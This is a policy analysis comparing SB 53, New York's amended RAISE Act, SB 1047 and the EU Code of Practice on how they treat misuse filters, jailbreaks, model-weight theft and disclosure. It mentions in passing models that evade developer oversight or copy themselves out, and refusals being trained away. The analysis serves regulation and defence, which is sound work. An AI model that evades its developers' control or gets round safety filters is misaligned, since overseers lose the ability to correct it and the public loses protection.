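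California's legislative history supports the same reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the framework must explain how a developer assesses catastrophic risks, including "whether those risks arise from misuse or model evasion". Those words do not appear in the ten items, but California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear. SB 53 also requires a liberal construction in line with its purposes. The amended RAISE Act has no such requirement, and its finding is shorter. In New York the argument rests on the definition alone, which is probably enough for weapons.

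Item 7, on cybersecurity, covers much less than SB 1047's cybersecurity duty. It concerns only precautions against the modification or transfer of model weights, such as an intruder copying the weights of an unreleased model. If an intruder breaks in and queries the model without copying or changing anything, the developer would have to deal with the case under item 3 or item 10.

The word "unreleased" is slightly ambiguous. It could mean models that are not yet on the market, in which case protection of a model's weights would end when the model went on sale. It more likely means weights that the developer hasn't published, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their main models while keeping the weights secret, and theft remains a serious concern after launch.

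This drafting at least makes clear that a jailbreak is not a cybersecurity failure under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, because a subscriber who uses prompts to get past a model's filter neither changes nor moves the weights. SB 1047 had left the question open.

Item 10, on internal use, covers an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan an attack. Its only example is a model that circumvents oversight, but its general wording is broad enough to include a person. The newer laws cover this case more clearly than SB 1047, which did so only through the word "misuse" and a catch-all duty. However, they require the developer only to describe how it manages the risk, whereas SB 1047 required reasonable care.

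### From protocol to framework

In July 2025, the central document in SB 53 was still called a "safety and security protocol", the name used in SB 1047 and in the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed the month before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill with amendments that its author, Senator Wiener, had accepted. It defines the protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The signed law defines a "frontier AI framework" in the same words.

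The renaming itself therefore changed little. The contents of the document changed more.

| Point | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Description "in specific detail" | No stated level |
| Misuse | Named in the item on testing | Only in finding (j), as "malicious uses" |
| When a model reaches a threshold | The actions the developer will take at each threshold | Mitigations based on the results of assessments |
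| Cybersecurity | General practices, and protection of unreleased weights | Protection of unreleased weights |
| Repeatable results | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No such item |
| Shutdown | Whether the developer can promptly shut down copies it controls | No such item |
| Following the document | "Implement" | "Implement" and "comply with" |

The July item on testing covered risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of the developer or user. Paragraph (c) of the first RAISE Act's definition of a protocol also mentioned misuse in connection with tests. Neither text mentioned misuse in its provisions on mitigations, so a developer would have had to explain how it tested for jailbreaks but describe its filters under a general heading.

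The thresholds in item 2 of the signed law date from the July amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the bill covered testing and mitigation but would not reveal enough about what models could do. To show that developers already worked with thresholds, it quoted documents that Google and OpenAI had released with new models. Google's document discussed a model that could significantly assist with major cyberattacks, and OpenAI's discussed a model that could help novices create known biological threats. Both examples concern misuse, which is further reason to think legislators expected thresholds to address it.

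The name changed in the version of 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill had been narrowed since July to address opponents' concerns. The narrowed bill dropped the independent compliance audits that were due to begin in 2030. It also cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million dollars, although the July maximum had applied only to a developer that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from 100 million to 500 million dollars.

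The audit requirement had been in SB 53 for about seven weeks. The committee's July analysis partly justified it by pointing to New York, and called third-party audits arguably the most significant difference between the RAISE Act and SB 53. But the bill New York passed no longer included them, and the committee had linked to an earlier version. The analysis's other arguments for audits did not depend on this mistake.

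Besides checking compliance, the auditor would have had to report any part of the protocol that was too unclear for anyone to tell whether the developer had complied. This would have been particularly useful for misuse safeguards. For example, a promise to apply "appropriate" filters could easily have been reported as too unclear. The signed law has no equivalent, and it also lacks the July requirement of specific detail, which would have discouraged such promises.

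The September text did strengthen the duty to follow the document. The July draft required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol, but "implement", as in the first RAISE Act, might have meant only adopting one. The words "comply with" in the September text rule out that reading. A company that publishes a detailed account of its weapons filter is now bound by it, though this also gives the company a reason to publish less detail.

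### What New York kept and changed

New York reached the same position by replacing its law. Section 2 of the New York State Senate's S. 8828 repeals article 44-B of the General Business Law, which contained the first RAISE Act, and inserts a new article with the same number and title. The new article drops the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the ban on deployment at unreasonable risk, and both clauses that named misuse.

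The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions of the RAISE Act and describes the new framework requirements as copied from California. It wrongly lists audits and employee protections among the provisions that the amendments removed.

New York did not copy California's wording exactly. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" the ten items, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. A developer can describe its approach by stating principles, such as that it takes a layered view of misuse and adjusts its protections to the risk. "Handles" suggests a description of what the company does. A reader of a New York framework should be able to learn, for example, that a separate program screens requests about weapons, roughly when it applies, and what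 happens to an account that keeps triggering it.

The words "in detail" in New York's act restore part of a requirement that California weakened. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had thanked legislators there for changing the level of detail the bill required. In New York, a framework that covers mitigations in two vague sentences might be a violation, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish a "compliant document". California's Attorney General has the same power but would find it harder to show that a short description fails to comply.

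How much this matters depends on how companies respond. Cooley thinks a single approach to compliance is feasible if developers allow for the differences. A company that writes one framework for both states will have to satisfy the stricter wording, so New York's two extra words could also determine how much Californians learn. The new office in New York's financial regulator could add to this, since it can make rules and consider further publication requirements.

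Another small change concerns how much the legislatures expected from publication. The last finding in SB 53 gives greater transparency as the aim, but adds that everyone's safety will also depend on how careful developers are. New York's version replaces "but" with "and". In both laws, the duty of care that was central to SB 1047 remains only as an observation in the findings.

### The transparency report

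The framework describes a developer's general practice. Both laws also require the developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The developer can include this information in a system card or model card, which companies commonly publish when they release a model.

Every frontier developer, including those with revenue below $500 million, has to publish a basic report. It gives the developer's website and contact method, the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use. Only the restrictions and conditions address misuse. A developer can satisfy the requirement by publishing terms that forbid weapons work, but those terms will not deter someone planning a chemical attack.

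Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken to fulfil the framework. Those steps would normally include a filter. If the assessment found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the summary should disclose that finding and what the developer did about it.

The July draft would also have required developers to give the reasoning behind each decision to deploy, explain why their evidence supported their conclusions, and disclose whether a model had reached a threshold. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis prepared for the Assembly's floor vote in September, still described the report as covering whether a model had reached any risk thresholds. The signed text requires only a summary of the assessments' "results". That probably includes whether a model reached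 a threshold, but a developer could write a summary that leaves this unclear.

A new or substantially modified *model* triggers a new report, but many misuse filters are separate programs that run beside the model. If a developer loosens its filter a month after launch because customers complain about refused questions, it may not have modified the model, and so may not have to publish a new report. It would still have to comply with its framework, but the public might not learn of the change unless the framework described the filter's settings.

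### The case for disclosure

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the fullest argument for this approach. Governor Newsom commissioned it after he vetoed SB 1047, and a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley published it in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at length and presented SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations.

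The report starts from the premise that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. It compares them with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. Legislators who can't see the risk assessments can't tell whether a strict rule is necessary or useless. On this view, the public needs to know the risks, the mitigations and how the two relate before it can judge how well a developer manages the risks.

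This responds to a weakness in the case for SB 1047. Newsom's veto message called for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The International AI Safety Report, a review by about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an evidence dilemma in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting may leave society unprepared. A disclosure law imposes little burden if the fears prove exaggerated, and it will have produced some of the evidence for stronger rules if they prove justified.

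The working group also expected disclosure to create a "race to the top" among developers. If developers publish their precautions and outsiders verify them, customers and critics can see who falls short, and companies have reason to improve. Supporters of binding protocols also worry about competition, but they want the law to set the minimum.

Published claims about misuse filters are easier to verify than claims about the security of model weights, an advantage of disclosure that the committee's analyses do not mention. Outsiders can't check whether a company's servers are secure without breaking into them, but anyone with a subscription can try to get past a filter, and many researchers do this for a living. If a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, independent testers can find out within days whether it does. A false claim about filters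 is therefore more likely to embarrass the company than a false claim about weight security.

Developers were divided over SB 53, but Anthropic, one of the largest, supported it. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It said the requirements would formalise what it and several rivals already did. Without the law, it argued, companies could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as their models became more powerful.

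The letter is evidence that a leading developer could accept the law, which was uncertain after the fight over SB 1047. It is weaker evidence that the law will improve safety. A company that already publishes a framework has to change little to comply with a rule requiring one, and it benefits if competitors have to do the same. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, argued in its favour that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily, a point critics could also use against the bill.

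Before SB 53, though, a company that ran short of time could quietly skip its own launch procedure and risk only bad publicity. Now it risks a penalty if the procedure is in its framework. It also may not quietly stop publishing the framework.

### Criticism from both sides

The working group's own report supports critics who wanted SB 53 to require more. It described transparency as necessary but insufficient because "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", and called for third-party assessment by people without commercial ties to the developer. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed, comparing a law without outside checks to letting students grade their own exams. By September the bill had lost its audit requirement, so the "verify" half of the report's motto, "trust but verify", applied only where developers chose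 to invite outside assessors.

The immaturity of the auditing market doesn't explain the September removal of the audit requirement well. Commenters on a draft of the report had pointed out that there were few qualified evaluators, that the field lacked standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. But the July amendments had already allowed for these problems by delaying the audits until 2030, more than four years after the September change.

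Outside testers also lost whistleblower protection. SB 53's July draft covered contractors, but the signed law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this left out red-teamers, the outside specialists developers hire to attack their models before release. A contractor who finds that a weapons filter fails and sees the company launch anyway cannot rely on SB 53 if the company retaliates. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

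Defenders of the first RAISE Act object more broadly that disclosure lets companies set their own standard. A developer with an inadequate filter could have broken the first Act whatever its protocol stated, but may fully comply with the replacement if it promised nothing better. Developers can also lower their promises, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both let them make a material change to a framework and publish the new version, with a justification, up to 30 days later. A weaker policy on misuse could therefore be in force for a month before anyone outside the company learned of it.

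Supporters of disclosure can reply that the change and the reasons for it become public, and that a company will have trouble justifying weaker protections against biological weapons. A detailed framework, written by people who know the model, may also be easier to enforce than the first Act's general duty, which a court would have had to interpret from scratch. This reply is persuasive when companies write detailed frameworks, but at least in California, it doesn't address companies that don't.

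Companies' reports are also hard to compare. SB 53's findings call for "standardized, and objective" reporting, but the ten items standardise only the headings. One developer may set its biological threshold at help for novices and another at help for trained scientists, and each can report that its model fell below its own threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned that existing model cards varied so much that they could give a false impression of which models were safer. The "race to the top" will be hard to judge until developers agree on common tests.

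The California Chamber of Commerce and allied industry groups objected for different reasons, arguing that the bill should focus on the risk of the model and not the size of the developer. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built influential models with comparatively modest resources, and the working group's warning that thresholds based on a company's characteristics were generally undesirable. The objection is sound for misuse, because how much a model can help someone build a weapon does not depend on its developer's revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the computing threshold and have to publish only the basic transparency report, which contains nothing about filters.

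The reply is that such companies are rare because, according to Wiener, training at this scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars and most organisations that can afford it have substantial revenue. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and instructed the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. But the department can only advise, whereas the July draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation.

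The same groups wanted a clear statement that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model, but the signed law doesn't include one. The framework has to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", which suggests that it doesn't have to cover a copy retrained by outsiders. The position is less clear for the original model if its developer publishes the weights. Item 7 no longer applies once the weights are public, but item 3 does, so the developer must still describe its mitigations. An honest description would have to say that outsiders can remove the model's refusals in an afternoon.

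## Two lists in one framework: the EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice puts the two lists in separate commitments. Misuse safeguards such as filters and refusals fall mainly under Commitment 5, and protection of the model weights falls under Commitment 6.

### The duties behind the Code

The Code describes one way to meet obligations that the EU's AI Act already imposes on "providers", the Act's word for companies that develop AI models and put them on the market. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties that have applied since August 2025 to providers of models with systemic risk. Article 55(1) requires them to (a) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;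 (c) track serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 doesn't mention misuse. A weapons filter fits most naturally under point (b), because it reduces a risk that arises from the model's use, but *Recital 115* in the Act's preamble suggests it could instead fall under cybersecurity. The recital lists what cybersecurity protection should take into account where malicious use or attacks are concerned. The list includes "circumvention of safety measures", which is a fair description of a jailbreak, along with accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft.

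Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but impose no duties of their own, and the Code departs from recital 115. Commitment 6 cites that recital as part of its legal basis and adopts its references to unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft, but not to the circumvention of safety measures. The Code places resistance to jailbreaks under Commitment 5, which cites recital 114 on evaluation, adversarial testing and continuous mitigation.

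A later amendment to the AI Act fits the Code's choice better. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material if the provider lacks adequate "technical safety measures" against it. Under recital 12, examples of these measures include refusal training and filtering, and providers should account for people who get around them. The ban covers finished AI systems and only two kinds of content, so it doesn't settle how to read Article 55, but it suggests that legislators now see resistance to jailbreaks as part of what a safety measure should provide.

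### What a signature does

Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. This is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and following it creates a legal presumption of compliance. Following the Code carries less legal weight, since its objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

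A company that signs the Code doesn't have to invent and defend its own method. The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to keep the Code's application consistent.

The Code's status comes from *Article 56* of the Act, which the Digital Omnibus amended in 2026. The article requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Article 55 and to publish the result. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that this Code is adequate. If the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have issued common rules of its own. The amended article no longer contains a power to recognise codes formally through an implementing act, although DATUREX's *Art. 56 AI Act*, a summary by a German data-protection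 firm, still describes one.

### From the framework to the decision to release

The European Commission published the chapter in July 2025. It contains ten commitments divided into numbered measures. The first four cover the steps from writing a company's framework to deciding whether a model may go on the market.

Commitment 1 calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework in which the company defines risk tiers, or levels of dangerous capability, and describes both the safety and the security mitigations it would need at each one. For example, if a tier began where a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the framework would have to describe in general terms the filters, customer checks and protection of the weights that the company would put in place by then. The framework must also estimate when the company expects to reach the next tier. The company sends the AI Office an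 unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. At least once a year after releasing a model, the company assesses whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

Under Commitment 2, the company identifies the systemic risks of its model, which always include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It also writes scenarios showing how each risk might come about.

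Commitment 3 covers the analysis of those risks, and the rules on testing in Appendix 3 matter most for misuse. Testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help out of the model as the people in the misuse scenario. If the scenario involves a group that can retrain a model, the testers must try retraining it. They must also check whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and retraining, and must do so more thoroughly the more the company's case for release depends on those safeguards. A company that considers its model acceptable only because of a filter must therefore do more of this testing than one whose model has no useful information about nerve agents.

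Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the company also gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations. As long as the evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them for their findings. This protection goes further than SB 53's whistleblower protection, which leaves out contractors who test models for developers.

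Commitment 4 requires the company to justify its criteria for acceptable risk, define its risk tiers in measurable terms, and leave a safety margin in case people circumvent its mitigations. Measure 4.2 allows it to develop, release or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, strengthen its safeguards, and assess the risks again. This resembles the ban on release in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, except that in Europe the company sets the threshold for acceptable risk and must defend it.

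### Safety mitigations: Commitment 5

Commitment 5 has a single measure, which requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or retraining meant to remove refusals. The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so a filter that fails against ordinary jailbreaks cannot be appropriate, even if it works well on requests that don't try to evade it.

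Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations, four of which are familiar misuse safeguards. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, monitor and filter the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or stage access to it. Staging can include limiting use to vetted customers, widening access as monitoring results come in, and not publishing the weights at first. Most of the other examples concern the model's conduct or tools for other people, such as ways for AI agents to identify themselves.

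These are only examples, so a signatory without a filter doesn't automatically breach the Code, but it would have to show that its other measures keep the risk acceptable. The commitment also doesn't separate deliberate misuse from malfunction, so a company doesn't have to guess whether a dangerous answer would come from a malicious user or an unreliable model to know which duty applies.

### Security mitigations: Commitment 6

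Commitment 6 covers risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft. Its Measure 6.1 has the company define a Security Goal that states whom its protections should be able to stop. The goal must cover at least insiders, other attackers the company should expect, and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines the last group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to one million euros and existing hacking infrastructure, but no prior access to the company.

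The compulsory list does not name foreign intelligence services, whereas SB 1047 specifically mentioned advanced persistent threats. A company with a very capable model would still have trouble leaving intelligence services out, because the goal must reflect what the model can do and who the company should expect to want it.

Measure 6.2 refers to Appendix 4 for the list of protections. The protections for model weights include a register of every stored copy, encryption, and alerts when someone copies the files to an unmanaged device. The company also runs background checks to guard against insiders and isolates its models so that they cannot copy themselves out. It tests these protections with simulated attacks and, where appropriate, outside reviews. A company may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase protections in as a model becomes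 more capable.

| Point | Commitment 5: safety mitigations | Commitment 6: security mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Typical misuse case | A customer gets past the weapons filter | An intruder copies the weights and runs the model without the filter |
| Standard | Appropriate and sufficiently robust against attack | Adequate to meet the company's Security Goal |
| Listed measures | Eight examples, none compulsory | Objectives in Appendix 4, with substitutes allowed |
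| Publication of the weights | A decision the company can delay as a mitigation | Ends the commitment for that model |
| Exemption | None | Models less capable than one with downloadable weights |

The security measures apply until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them, so they continue after launch if customers can use the model but not download it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover "unreleased" weights but do not make clear whether that includes the weights of a model launched this way.

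A few cases still don't fit neatly on either list. For example, a criminal might take over a vetted biology laboratory's account and use it to query a version of the model with fewer restrictions. The vetting was a safety mitigation, but the criminal has gained unauthorised access. Commitment 6 is worded broadly enough to cover this, though most of Appendix 4 is about staff and weights, and it offers little to protect a customer's password. A sensible company would treat the hijacked account under both commitments.

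### The model report and incidents

Under Commitment 7, the company covers both lists again in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it normally submits to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The company describes all its safety mitigations, explains how they satisfy Measure 5.1 and states their limitations. It does the same for its Security Goal and the protections that meet it, including how far they follow guidance such as the RAND Corporation's report on securing model weights.

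In the report, the company must also compare the risks with its mitigations in place against the risks when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The AI Office can then see how much of the company's case depends on its filters and how much on the model's limited abilities. Measure 7.2 also requires the company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, such as a working jailbreak circulating on public forums.

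Under the newer American laws, a developer might loosen a filter after launch without having to publish a new transparency report. The Code's reporting rules also leave less room for this. The Code treats a model with different mitigations as a different version of that model. If a deliberate change materially undermines the justification for release, the company must redo the assessment and update the report before making the change available. A minor adjustment would not trigger this, but the company must still update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

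Commitment 9, on serious incidents, does not use the division. A company must report thefts of weights and cyberattacks involving its model as well as deaths and other serious harm, and its analysis of the cause must identify any mitigation that failed or was circumvented. A jailbreak that the company stops in time is at most a "near miss", which counts in later risk assessments but does not by itself require a report. Commitment 8 covers responsibility inside the company, and Commitment 10 covers record-keeping.

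### How the drafts divided the two lists

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, already had a Safety and Security Framework and separated the two kinds of mitigation, but as sub-measures of a single Measure 12. Sub-Measure 12.1 addressed risk from the *use* of a model, and Sub-Measure 12.2 addressed risk from the *possession* of its unreleased weights or of the information needed to train or use it.

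This test works well in most cases, since a subscriber with a clever prompt uses the model and a thief possesses it. It works less well when the thief runs the stolen weights to plan an attack, because the thief is then also using the model. The final text drops both terms and names the events that the security list should prevent.

The safety mitigations in the first draft were changes to the model's behaviour, safeguards around the model, and tools for other people. The draft did not mention jailbreaks there or include staged access among its examples. The final Measure 5.1 includes both, so the duty on misuse became more demanding as it went from a sub-measure to a full commitment. The first draft also said explicitly that protection of "unreleased" weights should continue for closed models after their release, which supports reading "unreleased" in the American laws as "unpublished".

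The drafters had also considered a different division, suggesting in their opening principles that measures might need to distinguish intentional risks from unintentional ones, including misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). That would have separated misuse from malfunction, and a refusal that guards against both would have had to appear in two places.

The first draft would have let a company describe, in its framework, conditions such as a cost-benefit analysis for going ahead with a deployment it would otherwise have stopped. A company might then have argued that a model's medical uses outweighed the weakness of its weapons filter. Under the final Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

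However, the drafters dropped their plans for numbers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released at the turn of the year, included sample key performance indicators, some of them quantitative, and called them preliminary. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March with what the drafters called substantial changes. The final chapter has commitments and measures but no performance indicators, and therefore no figure for how often a filter may fail. It relies on the terms "appropriate" and "state of the art", and defines the latter as going beyond the best practice that providers have accepted. These terms can still apply as new jailbreaks appear, but they leave a company less certain about when it has done enough.

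### The case for two lists

The best argument for a separate security list is that theft of the weights defeats nearly everything on the safety list at once. Customer vetting and the filters on the developer's servers don't apply to a stolen copy, and the thief can train the refusals away. The developer also can't withdraw the copy or patch it when someone finds a new weakness. Of the usual misuse safeguards, only the removal of dangerous material from the training data has much chance of surviving, and a determined group may be able to teach the model some of it again.

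Protecting the weights is therefore a condition for relying on the other safeguards. This may be unclear in a text that lists security as one item among many. Under the Code, a company with badly protected weights breaches Commitment 6 however well its filter works, unless the exemption applies.

The two lists also describe different attackers. Someone trying to jailbreak a model may be a teenager with a subscription, and the company learns of the attempt from its own logs. The thief described in the Code's glossary has colleagues, a budget and several months. Stopping these two attackers often takes different engineers, and the tests have little in common. It therefore makes sense to ask for a Security Goal to address theft and robustness to adversarial prompts to address jailbreaking.

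Because the Code lists safety and security measures separately, it can also make separate exceptions to each. Encrypting weights that anyone can download would be pointless, and the Code drops the security measures once weights are public but keeps the safety commitment. If the drafters had followed recital 115 and put jailbreaks under security, the same exceptions would have released companies from making their filters robust. This is probably the most important practical effect of how they divided the two lists.

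Supporters of a single protocol worry that two teams will each count on the other's precautions. Keeping one framework addresses this worry because the company makes a single decision about overall risk and has to consider both kinds of mitigation. The Code gives "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as an example of a suitable senior officer. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, drew up a sample framework mainly from the Code. The sample puts safety mitigations and security mitigations under separate headings in one chapter, followed by a section on the effectiveness of mitigations.

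Admirers of the chapter tend to praise its precision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chairs, who wrote the chapter and so were not neutral, considered it "the best framework of its kind in the world".

### The burden on developers

The chapter has ten commitments, four appendices and a glossary, which is a lot to follow even for a large company. A developer needs outside evaluators, a justified set of risk tiers, a long report for each model, and staff to keep it all current. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, a long time when a rival may release a model in the same month. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed while warning that parts of the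 AI Act could have unintended consequences.

The drafters reply that they wrote the chapter for some 5 to 15 companies, most of them very large. Smaller signatories may give less detail in their model reports, and several duties lapse or become lighter for a model that is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. This reply will weaken if the Commission leaves the computing threshold where it is and hundreds of models cross it, as the chairs feared.

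xAI's conduct is some evidence that developers can live with the chapter. The company called other parts of the AI Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and their copyright provisions an overreach. It nevertheless accepted that one portion promotes AI safety, and signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. A signature given for the sake of legal certainty doesn't prove that the burden is reasonable, but xAI could have refused, as Meta did.

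### Open-weight models

Measure 5.1 is harder to meet for developers who publish their weights. It requires mitigations that withstand retraining, taking into account how the company releases the model. Refusals and filters offer little protection once anyone can download a model, so a signatory that wants to publish a very capable model's weights would have to show that the model is acceptable without those safeguards, probably because it lacks dangerous knowledge. Critics can argue that this amounts to a ban on publishing the most capable models.

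The Code bans publishing a model's weights only where the unprotected model would pose an unacceptable risk. That seems right, since Measure 4.2's options of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model are of little use once thousands of people have copies. But the company has to predict what others will later build on the weights. The first draft included the question of how developers could monitor published models without major side effects for the people using them. The final Measure 3.5 suggests monitoring software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media, which may reveal misuse after it has happened but cannot prevent it.

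The Code exempts a model from the security list (Commitment 6) if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with downloadable weights, presumably because a thief could download the better model for free. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models. A closed model may be weaker in general but better at virology, which would still make it worth stealing for someone interested in that field. Signatories are supposed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so a company should probably claim the exemption only if the open model is at least as good in every dangerous field.

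The exemption also depends on other companies, because signatories are no longer committed to protecting their weaker models once a developer outside the Code publishes a more powerful one. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption. A company that dropped all its protections on this basis would be relying on the Commission to agree that having none was "adequate".

### A voluntary code and its signatories

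By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The list is shorter than at the start, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 names. Meta is still not on it, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

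The Safety and Security chapter probably concerns well under 22 companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that neither develop nor intend to develop a model with systemic risk may sign the chapter but don't have to. Several companies on the list are small or specialised.

A company with poor safeguards can decline to sign the Code, but it remains bound by Article 55. It also loses the legal certainty that signatories enjoy, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) noted. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. In response to such incentives, the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

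Both complaints have some merit. A company can decline to sign the Code, but it will then have to answer the AI Office's questions without relying on it. A more serious weakness is that the division into two lists binds only companies that accept it. If someone jailbreaks a Meta model that carries systemic risk, the AI Office would have to apply Article 55 directly, and recital 115 would give it grounds for treating the failure as a cybersecurity failure.

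## Which kinds of misuse each text reaches

Apart from SB 1047's cybersecurity duty, the American texts cover a weak filter only if its failure could contribute to a disaster of a defined kind and size. The five texts largely agree about weapons of mass destruction. They differ most about cyberattacks, where coverage may depend on how closely the attackers supervise the model.

### The definitions side by side

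SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act use the term "critical harm" for a disaster that a model causes or materially enables. The later laws, SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) and the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026), instead use "catastrophic risk". They define it in almost identical words as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to a disaster. The EU Code uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" and specifies four such risks.

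| Point | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No figure |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level assistance in creation or release | Enabling attacks or accidents |
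| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, whether the model conducts them or gives precise instructions | Only as crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Only with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Other conduct by the model itself | Serious crimes with limited human oversight | Serious crimes with no meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful oversight; evading the control of its developer or user | Loss of control |
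| Manipulation of people | Not named | Not named | Not named | Harmful manipulation |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing | Nothing | Other risks that the company identifies |

The American figures set the size of the disaster that a developer has to plan for. The duties apply even if nobody has died, because they concern what a model might do. For example, if the police arrest someone before he can poison anyone, other users can still exploit the weakness in the filter that helped him.

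SB 1047 never defined "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. Mass casualties were also its only measure of harm for weapons, so a radioactive device that made a business district unusable but hurt few people would have had to qualify under the clause on other grave harms. The first RAISE Act would have covered such a device if the damages reached $1 billion.

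The dollar amounts also measure different things. SB 1047 counted "damage" from a cyberattack without limiting it to property. The first RAISE Act counted "damages to rights in money or property", while SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count only damage to or loss of property. The latter two include intangible property but exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares. The difference could matter a great deal for a cyberattack that causes a blackout, which can cost an economy billions in lost production while damaging little equipment. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, such an attack might have to injure more than 50 people to qualify.

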